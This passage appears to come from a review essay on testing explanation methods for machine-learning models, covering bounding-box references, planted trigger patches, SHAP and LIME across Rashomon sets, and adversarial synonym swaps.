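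Tian and colleagues describe these predictions as resting on irrelevant features, but the score for classifiers does not quite establish that. It multiplies the relative fall in the label's probability by a term for its fall in rank, so the score is zero if the label still ranks first after the object is removed. A network whose confidence in "dog" drops from 0.9 to 0.3 scores zero if "dog" is still its top prediction, although it must have used the dog to some extent. On the other hand, the percentages omit every correct prediction with a probability below 0.5, whatever its relevancy score. They suggest that the problem is common but do not give an exact rate.

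The team checked the score by showing 100 images to five undergraduates, who judged how problematic each prediction was. Discarding low-confidence answers left 80 images, of which 49 were called problematic by at least one student. The students objected more often when the relevancy score was lower, as they should if the score is valid. But they made their judgments with the help of explanations from LIME, which hides parts of the input and records the effect, much as the relevancy score does. Using this check to decide whether boxes are a fair reference for explainers would therefore mean relying on an explainer, although the percentages themselves do not depend on LIME.

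*To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2021) presents a revised version of the test that does not use LIME. The team painted either the object or its background black, grey and white in turn. A prediction violated the relation if the label stayed the same when the object was covered and the network's confidence in it did not fall. It also violated the relation if the label changed when the background was covered. The team required a violation for at least two of the three colours.

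For NASNetLarge, the most accurate of the three ImageNet classifiers they examined closely, 826 predictions (about 2% of its correct ones) violated the first relation and 3,634 (about 9%) violated the second. For MobileNet, the least accurate, the counts were 222 (about 0.6%) and 6,622 (about 19%). The networks' confidence seldom stayed as high after the object was removed, but they quite often failed to recognize the object without its background. In many of these cases the network probably used both the object and the background. A faithful map would then highlight some of the background, and if the box were larger than the highlighted area, IoMin would lower the map's score for each highlighted pixel outside the box.

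Two graduate students inspected samples of the violations to check whether the pictures had been altered as intended. When the team had painted over the object, it was gone in only 64.1% of the sampled cases. The failures usually occurred because the photograph contained several objects of the same kind and the dataset had a box around only one. In a picture labelled "confectionery", most of the sweets were still visible. In another, the box left out the top half of a drilling platform. A faithful map might highlight the sweets that had no box, and a tester using boxes as the reference would count that as a mistake.

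For the second relation, the object was still intact in 96.4% of the sampled cases. This confirms that the pictures were built correctly, but not that the networks had relied on the background. A network may stop predicting the label because a dog in front of uniform black is so unlike the photographs it was trained on. The team deliberately ignored realism, describing the alterations as extreme cases similar to a blocked camera. Fan and colleagues squeezed the background, a milder change that would probably affect fewer predictions.

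Tian and colleagues also found more violations among photographs with small objects. A map is least likely to hit a small box by chance, so small boxes would otherwise be the most useful for testing maps.

He and colleagues built a network for which a box around the object would usually be the wrong reference. They trained it on composite pictures of airplanes on a coast and cats in a bedroom, and it reached 96.65% accuracy. It classified 90.10% of pictures correctly from the background alone but only 58.45% from the object alone, where guessing would give about 50%. When cats were placed on the coast and airplanes in the bedroom, its answer matched the background 64.55% of the time.

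Integrated Gradients highlighted both the airplane and the sky behind it. A variant that combines Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad highlighted mainly the sky. When He and colleagues compared the maps with a mask of the background, the variant had a structural similarity of 0.81 and plain Integrated Gradients had 0.25. A tester who used the airplane's box would have preferred Integrated Gradients. The background mask is much closer than the box to what the network used, though it is an imperfect reference because the network did learn a little from the objects.

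Even rare errors of this kind can reverse a ranking. Suppose a network relies on the background for 5% of its correct predictions. A tool that always highlights the object matches every box, while a tool that always highlights what the network used fails to match 5% of them, so the faithful tool ranks lower. Adding more photographs reduces random error but doesn't correct this bias. The metamorphic relation has the same weakness, because editing the background can change what the network relies on, and then a faithful map has to change too.

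### What the patches add

The trigger pictures avoid most of this difficulty because the tester does not have to guess what the network uses or rely on human ideas about what makes a dog a dog. When the tester adds the patch to a photograph that the network labels "dog", the label changes to the planted class. Nothing else in the picture is different, so the patch must have caused the change. The explainer that runs an object detector would still shade the dog, and the tester would see that it was wrong.

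The tester has to make sure that the backdoor works, because if only some patched pictures receive the planted class, the others have no known answer. He and colleagues make a related criticism of the study by Fan and colleagues. They point out that the network may not have learned every feature of the patch and might respond only to the colour yellow or to one corner of the square. IoMin helps in such cases. If the network uses only the left half of a 10-by-10-pixel patch, a map of exactly those 50 pixels is completely faithful. Its IoMin is 1, but its IoU is only 0.5.

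The same leniency helps blurry maps. A patch is usually smaller than the highlighted region, so IoMin is usually the share of the patch that the map covers, regardless of what else the map highlights. If the map contains 1,000 pixels and the patch 100, a tool can cover the patch with a tenth of its map, spread the rest over the lawn, and still score 1. Grad-CAM has large cells, but spilling over the edges of the patch would not lower its score. A tester could guard against this by also reporting the share of the map that falls outside the patch.

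He and colleagues raise a second objection, that even careful edits can produce images unlike any the network was trained on. An object pasted into a photograph may have hard edges or the wrong lighting, and if the network responds to those, a faithful explainer should highlight them. The objection also applies to trigger pictures once the tester inserts or deletes objects around the patch. The starting reference is sound, but requiring the map to stay the same is justified only if the network ignores the edit.

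Their alternative leaves the test picture alone and changes the network gradually. They take a normal network, train it on pictures with the patch, and save a copy at regular intervals. For each copy, they record the probability it gives the planted class for a patched picture and the share of the patch covered by the top tenth of the map. As the network learns to rely on the patch, the two numbers should rise together. In one example, the correlation between them was 0.979 for a plain gradient map and 0.607 for LIME.

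This requires the network to learn only part of the patch. But correlation measures whether two numbers move in step, regardless of how much they move. A tool whose maps covered 1% of the patch at the start and 10% at the end could have a perfect correlation and still miss most of the patch.

A patch is also easy to find because it is small and conspicuous and can determine the label by itself. In an ordinary photograph, the evidence for "dog" may be spread over the ears, the fur and the lead. A tool that misses the patch has clearly failed, but one that finds it may still do badly on the ordinary photograph. The most informative way to check the ranking by Fan and colleagues is to compare the tools' results on trigger pictures with their results on photographs with boxes. If Grad-CAM leads on both, its lead can't be due only to a preference for objects.

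## SHAP and LIME tested across equally accurate models

Boxes and planted patches can test explanations for photographs, but people also use SHAP and LIME on tables of numbers about houses, patients or borrowers, where nobody has marked the columns a model should use. Spieker and colleagues test explanations for such tables by shifting the values in one column at a time and comparing the effect on the prediction with the column's attribution. They do this for many models that are about equally accurate, so they can also check whether models with different explanations behave differently.

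### The Rashomon set

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to a common situation in which many models fit the same data about equally well but differ on which features matter. He called it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film about witnesses who give conflicting accounts of a crime. A Rashomon set is a collection of such models. Its definition varies from study to study, as *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, points out. Spieker and colleagues admit every model f whose mean squared error (MSE) on the test data is within 15% of the lowest they observed:

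MSE(f) ≤ 1.15 × lowest MSE

They trained 85 candidate models on each of two public datasets. California Housing has 20,640 entries with eight features each, and the models predict the median house value. Wine Quality lists eleven chemical measurements for 1,599 red wines, and the models predict a tasting score. The candidates included linear models with and without polynomial terms, kernel methods and neural networks. They also included random forests and similar models, which average many decision trees, and boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

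Most candidate models were not accurate enough to qualify. On the housing data, 16 qualified, all of them boosted trees. On the wine data, 27 qualified: 16 that average their trees' predictions and 11 boosted trees. Every model in both sets consists of decision trees, and many differ only in the random seed, because the team trained each type with four seeds.

Spieker and colleagues computed SHAP and LIME attributions for these models on 50 test inputs and scaled each explanation so that its largest score was 1. They then added a fixed amount δ to one feature at a time and recorded how the prediction changed. As a control, they repeated the tests with random attributions.

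### Five relations

Let aᵢ(f) be the absolute value of feature i's attribution for model f, and let dᵢ(f) be the absolute change in the prediction when δ is added to feature i alone. A model's top feature is the one with the largest attribution. The table lists the five relations for two models f and g from the same Rashomon set.

| Relation | In symbols | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ranking: a feature with a larger attribution moves the prediction more | aⱼ(f) > aₖ(f) ⇒ dⱼ(f) > dₖ(f) | Share of inputs on which the top feature moves the prediction more than the bottom one; also the rank correlation between a and d over all features |
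| 2. Direction: if two models have the same top feature, shifting it moves both predictions the same way | top(f) = top(g) = i ⇒ both predictions rise or both fall when i shifts | Share of pairs with the same top feature that comply |
| 3. Divergence: if two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own | top(f) = i, top(g) = j ⇒ dᵢ(f) > dⱼ(f) and dⱼ(g) > dᵢ(g) | Share of pairs with different top features that comply |
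| 4. Irrelevance: shifting a feature with almost no attribution has little effect | aᵢ(f) ≈ 0 ⇒ dᵢ(f) ≈ 0, and the explanation barely changes | Share of low-rated features whose shift changes the prediction or the explanation beyond a tolerance |
| 5. Proportion: the top two features move the prediction in the ratio of their attributions | d₁(f) / d₂(f) ≈ a₁(f) / a₂(f) | Share of inputs on which the ratios match within a tolerance |

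The paper states the divergence relation in two ways, which can give different results. The definition of the measure, which the table follows, compares two features within each model. The passage that introduces the relation compares the two models on each feature, so f must react to feature i more strongly than g does. Suppose f changes by 3 when i shifts and by 2 when j shifts, while g changes by 4 and 5, respectively. The first version holds because each model reacts more to its own top feature, but the second fails because g reacts more than f to both features.

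### Violation rates

The table gives violation rates as percentages of the cases to which each relation applies.

| | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Rank correlation between a and d | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Divergence | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
| Pairs with different top features | 10% | 3% | 12% | under 0.1% |
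| Irrelevance | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Proportion | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Random attributions would violate the ranking relation about half the time, so both explainers did much better than chance. But this measure compares only the top feature with the bottom one, which should be the easiest pair to rank correctly. A rank correlation of 0.3 over all eleven wine measurements means only about six pairs in ten were in the matching order, compared with five in ten by guessing. Spieker and colleagues attribute the weaker results on wine to correlations among the measurements.

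The divergence relation failed in most of the cases to which it applied, but it applied to few. Sixteen housing models form 120 pairs, which gives 6,000 comparisons over 50 inputs. The top features differed in about 600 of these under SHAP and about 180 under LIME, and many of those comparisons involve near-copies of the same model. The relation is also hard to satisfy by chance. If each of its two inequalities were a coin toss, both would hold a quarter of the time, and the violation rate would be 75%, close to the observed rates. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations in a Rashomon set are "often artifacts of explainer behavior rather than model behavior". That would follow if SHAP should be judged by its reaction to a shift, but this standard is doubtful.

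Under the irrelevance relation, 26% to 33% of the features that the explainers rated as unimportant still affected the prediction or the explanation. The rate was 100% for the random control, probably because random attributions change at every draw, which violates the relation's requirement that the explanation stay stable. The control is therefore a poor guide to how often a randomly chosen feature would affect the prediction. Spieker and colleagues give two reasons why the explainer may not be at fault. All the features may matter, including the one ranked last, and a feature with little influence overall may matter for particular inputs because it interacts with others.

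### Violations without an error

A function with three inputs shows how an explainer can violate the ranking relation while doing exactly what its definition requires:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.1·x₃

For the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 1.1. SHAP adds the features one at a time, with absent features set to 0. Whichever of x₁ and x₂ comes first raises the output by 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5. The third feature always adds 0.1. The three values add up to 1.1, as they should.

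When features are removed one at a time from the full input, only removing x₃ changes the output. Without x₁, the maximum is still 1 because x₂ is present, and vice versa. SHAP ranks x₃ below both of these features, so the rank correlation between its scores and the effects of removal is −1, the worst possible result.

| Feature | Shapley value | Change when removed | Change when raised by 0.5 | Change when lowered by 0.5 |
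|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Spieker and colleagues shift features instead of removing them, which makes the test result depend on the direction of the shift. Raising each feature by 0.5 produces changes that rank the features in the same order as their Shapley values. Lowering each by 0.5 reverses that order, even though the model and the explanation are the same.

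The example sets absent features to 0, but *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compares eight versions of SHAP that define absence differently. A tester who finds a violation would have to say which version should satisfy the relation.

SHAP can violate the ranking relation even on a linear model, where features don't interact. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) gives the SHAP value of a feature in such a model as its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Suppose f = 2x₁ + x₂, both features average 0, and the input is (0.1, 3). The SHAP values are 0.2 and 3, so x₂ ranks first. But adding 1 to each feature in turn changes the output by 2 and 1, so x₁ ranks first. The rankings differ because SHAP measures how far each feature's current value moves the prediction from the average prediction, while the shift measures how the prediction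 would respond to a further change.

The same calculation makes the high violation rates for the proportion relation less surprising. In a linear model, the ratio of two SHAP values equals the ratio of the effects of a shift only if both features are equally far from their averages, so a correct SHAP calculation would fail this test on most inputs.

With some settings, LIME works more like the shift test. The usual version for tables first sorts each column's values into bins, but users can turn this step off. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) cites a result that LIME's coefficients then come close to those of gradient methods. A small fixed shift also measures the gradient, so turning off binning would give LIME an advantage in the ranking and proportion tests. On housing, LIME had a higher rank correlation than SHAP and far fewer violations of proportion,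 but on wine the two were almost level. Spieker and colleagues do not report LIME's settings, which makes its lead on housing hard to interpret. An explainer that used the size of each shift's effect as the attribution, a method similar to leave-one-out, would never violate either relation.

### Why the LIME explanations agree

On the wine data, LIME gave the same top feature in more than 99.9% of comparisons between the 27 models. On the housing data, it did so in 97% of comparisons. SHAP was less consistent, giving two models the same top feature in 88% to 90% of comparisons.

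LIME's agreement across the wine models could mean that one feature dominates in all of them, in which case LIME is right and SHAP's differences are minor. Or the models may use different features and LIME may smooth the differences away. When Spieker and colleagues report the wine results, they lean towards the first interpretation and say that the models reflect the true importance of the features. In their discussion they leave the matter open and warn practitioners not to take LIME's agreement as evidence that the models work alike. They have no independent record of which features the models use, and their metamorphic relations can't provide one. The divergence relation applies only when top features differ, so it hardly tests LIME. If pairs that agree count as passes, LIME gets a perfect score on wine, but so would a method that always gave the same explanation.

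LIME's procedure gives some reason to suspect smoothing. According to Garreau and von Luxburg, the default version for tables divides each column into four bins and builds artificial rows by picking a random bin for every column. These rows range over the whole dataset, though rows that share more bins with the original get more weight. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, with enough samples, the explanation depends only on which bins the input falls into, and that a small change to the model has only a small effect on the coefficients. Two models that split the alcohol column at slightly different points could easily get almost the same explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg also show that LIME can produce misleading artefacts for models that divide the data into regions. Decision trees do this, and all the models in both Rashomon sets consist of decision trees.

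LIME can also rank one feature clearly first when the model has no top feature. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier mathematical analysis of LIME, applied it to the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, which depends equally strongly on both features. LIME gave x₁ a much larger coefficient. If LIME's settings skew its results towards one feature like this, they could do so for 27 similar models at once.

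Someone could investigate this by repeating the comparison of the 27 models at several neighbourhood widths and checking whether they still share a top feature. The width determines how quickly a row loses weight as it becomes less like the original. *OptiLIME* (2020) found that wider neighbourhoods made LIME's explanations more stable, but its linear model matched the original model less closely. In *S-LIME* (2022), Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues explained a random forest trained on a different wine dataset. Changing the width from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features, and reducing it to 0.1 made every score zero. Narrow neighbourhoods can also make explanations differ through sampling noise, so the tester would need to run LIME repeatedly on a single model to measure how much disagreement comes from noise alone.

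The similarity of the models supports the other reading. Thackshanaramana compared the explanations of models that made the same predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. The rankings agreed well within a family of models and much less between families, such as trees and linear models. In one example, boosted trees and a linear model both rated a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor was prior convictions for the trees and age for the linear model. The pattern also appeared with LIME, so LIME does not remove every difference between models. But the sets that Spieker and colleagues used contained no linear models or neural networks, because none were accurate enough. Thackshanaramana also compared whole rankings, which can differ even when two models share a top feature.

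A slightly different tolerance would probably not have changed much. The housing set already contained the same number of models at a tolerance of about 10%. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that for image classifiers, the similarity of explanations within a Rashomon set hardly depended on the tolerance. A tolerance loose enough to admit linear models would make the comparison more informative, but the models would no longer be about equally accurate.

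SHAP's disagreements may also reflect real differences between models, even between boosted-tree models that differ only in their seed. When two columns carry almost the same information, the one used by the first tree tends to dominate the later trees. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) calculate that, in an idealized case, the favoured column gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.8 that is about 2.8 times as much, and a different seed can reverse which column is favoured.

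Caraker and colleagues derive a general limit from this. Suppose one accurate model relies more on column A and another relies more on column B. A faithful ranking has to put A first for one model and B first for the other, but a ranking that stays stable after retraining has to be the same for both. A ranking therefore can't be both faithful and stable unless it leaves A and B tied. They stress that this is not a criticism of SHAP, which calculates each model's Shapley values correctly. If the wine models differ in this way, SHAP is right to give them different top features, and LIME's agreement across them is a fault.

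In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) say that explanations should differ when models reach the same predictions in different ways and match when models reach them in the same way. To apply this standard to LIME, a tester needs models that are known to work differently. One way to get them would be to withhold a different column from each model during training, since a model can't use a column it never received.

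### Unrealistic inputs and other limits

Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that shifting one feature at a time can create inputs unlike any in the data. In the housing data, for example, shifting a San Francisco neighbourhood's longitude two degrees west puts it in the Pacific. We can learn little about how a model values real houses from its predictions for houses in the sea. Rawal and colleagues object to this kind of test in general, because two models can behave identically on realistic inputs and differently on unrealistic ones. They propose checking instead how well the highest-ranked features predict the model's output on real rows of data. This avoids unrealistic inputs, but a feature the model ignores can still score well if it is closely correlated with one the model uses.

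The results also depend on the size of the shift, which Spieker and colleagues chose from preliminary experiments without testing a wide range. This could matter a great deal for models built from decision trees, because a tree's prediction stays constant until a value crosses one of its thresholds. A small shift in even an important feature may not change the prediction, while a larger one may cross several thresholds at once. Spieker and colleagues also note that the 15% tolerance was an empirical choice, that they used only 50 test inputs, that ties can distort the rank correlations, and that both datasets are small tables on which the models predict a number. They leave open whether the results would carry over to images, text or deep networks.

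### Related tests from 2026

In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) measure how much SHAP and Integrated Gradients explanations shift under small, realistic changes, such as slight disturbances of the input. Their test resembles a metamorphic test, although they do not use the term. Other researchers use explanations to design metamorphic tests of the model, as in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026).

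In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply metamorphic testing to the explanations that language models write for their repairs of faulty programs. Their tool, MetaReJ, rewrites the faulty program in several ways. Some rewrites preserve the bug, for example by rearranging the conditions, while others produce a different bug, for example by changing "at least zero" to "more than zero". Given its original repair, the language model explains how to fix each new version and then judges whether the new explanation also applies to the original program. It should answer yes when the bug is the same and no when it is different. If more than half of the answers are wrong, MetaReJ flags the original explanation as incorrect.

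Unlike Spieker and colleagues, this team could check its results against human judgments. Two annotators independently judged 1,756 explanations from three repair systems, with a third joining when they disagreed or were unsure, and found 69.3% of them incorrect. Of the explanations that MetaReJ flagged, between 88% and 96% were incorrect, depending on the system. Flagging every explanation would have given between 57% and 88%, so a violation was some evidence of an error. But MetaReJ missed between 28% and 50% of the incorrect explanations, since a model can make the same mistake consistently.

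The team also tested each relation alone to see how much it contributed. They measured the correlation between MetaReJ's verdicts and the human labels, where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation was between 0.34 and 0.43 with both relations, at most 0.20 with only the rewrites that preserved the bug, and at most 0.23 with only the rewrites that changed it.

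MetaReJ relies on the language model to judge its own explanations, which looks circular, but the human labels provide an independent check. Replacing this judge with a different, more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, lowered the correlation for all three repair systems. However, the labels record whether an explanation describes the bug correctly, not whether it is faithful to how the model arrived at the repair.

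## Explanations used to test the model instead

Suppose someone replaces a word in a film review with a synonym, and the classifier's prediction stays the same but the explanation changes. The explainer may be unstable, or the classifier may have reached the same prediction in a different way, which the new explanation correctly reflects. Some researchers who run this experiment blame the explainer, and others blame the model.

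### Blaming the explainer

*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents a search program called ExplainFooler. It ranks the words of a text by leave-one-out and works down the list, trying up to 50 near-synonyms for each word. It discards candidates that change the label or stray too far from the original meaning, and keeps the one whose explanation differs most from the original's. The team used it to attack Integrated Gradients and LIME on three language models, and report that the rank correlation between old and new explanations fell by over 20% when fewer than 10% of the words had changed.

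The table gives the average correlations for Integrated Gradients on SST-2, a set of short film reviews. For the random columns, the team picked a candidate without looking at its explanation.

| Share of words changed | DistilBERT, searched | DistilBERT, random | RoBERTa, searched | RoBERTa, random | BERT-adv, searched | BERT-adv, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
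| 40% to 50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

Choosing synonyms at random lowered the correlation by about 20%, and choosing them by search lowered it by nearly twice as much. So explanations also change under ordinary synonym swaps, but we can't tell why from the correlations.

One of the team's examples suggests that the model was partly responsible. DistilBERT labelled "a sometimes tedious film" negative with a confidence of 0.98. After three words were replaced, the text read "a occasionally exasperating flick", and DistilBERT still labelled it negative, but with a confidence of 0.57, barely above chance. The Integrated Gradients scores had to change, because they must add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for the baseline. The ranking of the words by score could have stayed the same, but the drop in confidence shows that the model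 did not treat the two texts alike.

Falling confidence can't be the whole explanation, though. RoBERTa's average confidence stayed at 0.98 even with four words changed, and its explanations still shifted.

To test whether the model or the explainer causes the fragility, Sinha and colleagues included BERT-adv, a model trained on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model give the wrong label. Its explanations were the least stable of the three models, and they concluded that the explainers are fragile even on a more robust model. But their results don't include the same model without adversarial training, so the effect of that training is unknown. Adversarial training also rewards a model for keeping its label when the input is altered, and the model may do so by relying on different words.

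With images, adversarial training had the opposite effect. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *SAFARI*, used a genetic algorithm to find the noise that changes a saliency map most without changing the label. For networks with ordinary training, the search reduced the average correlation between the old and new maps to between 0.02 and 0.08 on three image datasets. They estimated that random noise of the same strength would typically push the correlation below 0.4 with a probability of about 2% on MNIST digits and roughly one in a hundred million on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A successful search can therefore find bad cases that users would rarely meet.

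Adversarial training raised the worst-case correlation from 0.02 to 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.08 to 0.55 on photographs of faces, but it reduced accuracy somewhat. The team changed only how the network was trained, so the instability can't have come from the explainer alone.

Huang and colleagues say they test the "coupled" model and explainer, but they also use the results to rank explainers. On MNIST, Integrated Gradients and the related method DeepLIFT were the most stable, while Guided Backpropagation and gradient times input did poorly. The comparison is fair in that every explainer was applied to the same network. But if the noise made the network rely on different pixels, the most stable explainer may be the one whose explanations failed to reflect that change.

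### Blaming the model

Testers often check an image classifier by blurring or rotating a picture and requiring the same label. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2022), in *Unveiling Hidden DNN Defects with Decision-Based Metamorphic Testing*, object that a network can keep its label by luck. With two classes, a network that ignores the picture and guesses will be right half the time. They therefore require the network's "decision" to stay the same as well, by which they mean the parts of the picture it relies on. An explainer supplies the decision, which gives four possible outcomes:

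| | Decision unchanged | Decision changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Label unchanged** | No defect | Hidden defect |
| **Label changed** | Considered impossible | Defect that ordinary tests also find |

In their main example, a network labeled a picture "hummingbird" and the explanation marked the bird. When the team rotated the picture 90 degrees, the label stayed the same, but the explanation marked a flower with a similar outline. The network still labeled the picture "hummingbird" after the team erased everything except the flower.

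The explainer is DeepLIFT, which works backwards through the network like LRP but scores each pixel by comparison with a reference input. An automatic cut-off keeps the pixels with high positive scores. Standard image-processing steps then fill small holes and remove isolated specks, leaving connected regions such as a wheel or an ear. The team undoes any rotation, then compares the regions for the original and altered pictures using intersection-over-union (IoU). If the label is unchanged and the IoU is below 0.2, they count the case as a hidden defect.

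They tested ten image classifiers with changes such as blurring, rotation, artificial weather, new artistic styles and adversarial noise. The classifiers misclassified only about 1.5% of the altered pictures. Of the rest, 20% to 30% had an IoU below 0.2. By this count, hidden defects were 13 to 20 times as common as the errors that ordinary tests find.

The accuracy of the count depends on DeepLIFT's regions, which the team checked in two ways. When they kept only the marked regions, the networks gave the same label in 96% to 98% of cases. When they covered those regions, the label changed in every case on ImageNet and in 92% to 94% of cases on the two smaller datasets. The raw DeepLIFT pixels passed each check only about half the time. The two checks are more convincing together, because if the network could still recognize the bird in the rotated picture, covering the flower should have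 left the label unchanged.

But covering part of a picture can change the label because the result looks unlike anything in the training data. With 1,000 possible labels, covering almost any large area might change it. Yuan and colleagues compared their regions with raw DeepLIFT pixels, not with random regions of the same size and shape, so it is unclear how much of the success came from choosing the right place.

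They also collected 10,000 human judgments. Fifteen doctoral students saw the regions for an original picture and its altered copy, and said whether both showed the same parts of the picture. Ten other people did a version of the task in which they saw the regions for only two seconds. When the IoU was below 0.2, nearly everyone said that the regions differed. This supports 0.2 as a threshold for a visible difference between two explanations, but it doesn't show that either explanation was right about the network, which the participants had no way of knowing.

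Even a real change in the evidence a network uses is not necessarily a defect. A network that can recognize an ambulance by either its siren or its cross is arguably better than one that needs both. Yuan and colleagues concede that their rule may look too strict for classification, but argue that a missing part could matter more in tasks such as driving, where other software uses the network's internal features.

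Huang and colleagues searched for this supposedly impossible outcome, using noise that changed the label while preserving the map. For networks with ordinary training, they found cases where the old and new maps had an average correlation of 0.85 or more. A network can rely on the same region and give a different answer, or an explainer's map can fail to reflect the change, so the outcome does occur when the decision comes from an explainer.

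### A model that shows which words it used

Ju and colleagues built a two-stage film-review classifier that can reveal a change in the model without an explainer, because it classifies each review using only a visible selection of a fifth of the words. With this restriction, it classified 85.6% of SST-2 reviews correctly, compared with 86.4% for an ordinary model that the same team trained.

To alter the reviews, they adapted TextFooler, a program that normally swaps words until a model changes its label. Their version kept the label the same and looked for swaps that made the new selection overlap least with the original. They treated a synonym as identical to the word it replaced, so a swap alone did not count as a difference. Changing 10% of the words could replace the whole selection in nearly a third of the reviews, and changing 20% could do so in about half. On a scale where 1 means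 identical selections, the average overlap was 0.32 with 10% of the words changed and 0.18 with 20%.

A model may therefore reason differently about two inputs even if they have similar meanings and it gives them the same label. Ordinary language models are also vulnerable to adversarial word swaps, so it is plausible that they sometimes give the same label for different reasons.

The experiment doesn't show how often that happens in an ordinary model, which receives every word and can rely on many of them to different degrees. The first stage in the experiment has to choose a fifth of the words, or about two in a ten-word review, so a slight change in how it chooses could replace the whole selection. In an ordinary model, a slight change might only shift some weight from one word to another.

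The selection isn't a complete record of the reasoning either. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that similar selections don't prove similar reasoning, since the model might process the same words differently. The model might also select different words on two occasions after reaching the verdict in the same way. The first stage reads the whole review, and the team trained both stages together, so the first stage could work out the verdict itself and pass on whichever words signal it.

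This experiment shows that the evidence from Sinha and colleagues is compatible with a sound explainer. It doesn't show that the explainers they attacked are sound, because it didn't apply Integrated Gradients or LIME to the two-stage model.

### Why a violation counts against the pair

In a metamorphic test of this kind, the tester can't directly observe whether the model's reasoning changed or whether the explainer reported it correctly.

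| | Explanation unchanged | Explanation changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning unchanged** | Both pass | The explainer is at fault |
| **Reasoning changed** | The explainer missed a change | The explainer may be right |

The tester can see whether the explanation changed, but not whether the model's reasoning did. A changed explanation could mean that the reasoning changed, that the explainer made a mistake, or both. To attribute the change to the explainer, the tester has to assume that the reasoning stayed the same, as Fan and colleagues did when they altered the backgrounds of photographs. A tester who attributes the change to the model instead has to assume that the explainer is sound.

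More test cases don't help, because the violation rate combines two unknown rates. Let r be the share of cases in which the model's reasoning changes, and let s be the share of the remaining cases in which the explanation changes anyway. If the explainer never misses a real change, the violation rate is

v = r + (1 − r) × s

A violation rate (v) of 25%, in the middle of the range that Yuan and colleagues found, fits equally well with a perfect explainer and a network that changes its reasoning in a quarter of cases (r = 0.25, s = 0), or with a perfectly consistent network and an unstable explainer (r = 0, s = 0.25). It also fits many mixtures, such as r = 0.10 and s = 0.17. Testing ten thousand more pictures would measure v more precisely but would not separate r from s.

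The two kinds of study can't independently support each other, because each would be justifying its assumption with a result that depends on the other's assumption. DeepLIFT was among the most stable explainers in the tests by Huang and colleagues, but stability is a virtue in an explainer only if the network's reasoning stays the same, and the defect counts imply that it often doesn't. Similarly, using an explainer to confirm that the network still relied on the same pixels would support the stability ranking only if that explainer were reliable. The studies also used different alterations, so a network could be consistent under faint noise and inconsistent under rotation, but showing this would require evidence that doesn't rely on the same explainers.

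### Ways to separate the model from the explainer

Ju and colleagues suggest two ways to make it more likely that the model's reasoning stays the same. One is to test explainers on models made more robust by adversarial training or similar defences. The other is to calibrate the model's confidence scores, so that they reflect how often it is right, and then exclude predictions with low confidence.

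Both suggestions should reduce the problem, but neither guarantees consistent reasoning. A confidence filter would remove "a occasionally exasperating flick", but it would keep most of the RoBERTa cases, where confidence hardly changed. Yuan and colleagues point out that a trained network can be highly confident about random noise, which is why calibration matters. An explainer that is stable on a robust model may also be less stable on the models people use.

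Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, allow the explanation to change if the model does. They criticize earlier stability measures for assuming that a model behaves the same way on similar inputs. In a small example, a network gave some slightly altered points the same label as the original, but its internal values for them were closer to those of the other class. Their measure divides the change in the explanation by the change inside the model:

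instability = largest value, over the altered inputs, of (relative change in explanation) / (relative change in internal values)

Dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the model's internal values makes a large change in the explanation count for less if the internal values also changed a lot. For models whose internals are inaccessible, the divisor is the change in the output scores that the model converts into a label.

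This uses evidence that doesn't come from an explainer, but the measure compares only the sizes of the two changes. If the model shifts its reliance from "tedious" to "film" and the explanation shifts from "tedious" to "a", the explanation is wrong but may score as well as a correct one. Internal values can also change without affecting the answer, which would make an unstable explainer look acceptable. An explainer that always returned the same scores would get a perfect result.

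A tester can isolate some of an explainer's instability by running it repeatedly on the same model and input, so that any variation must come from the explainer. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each explainer 50 times in this way. They compared the spread of each feature's 50 scores with the spread for other features, and measured how far down the ranking the features remained clearly separate. With a random forest as the model, SHAP did at least as well as LIME on 74% of the inputs from a heart-disease dataset and on all the inputs from two other datasets. SHAP's scores on those two datasets were practically identical from run to run.

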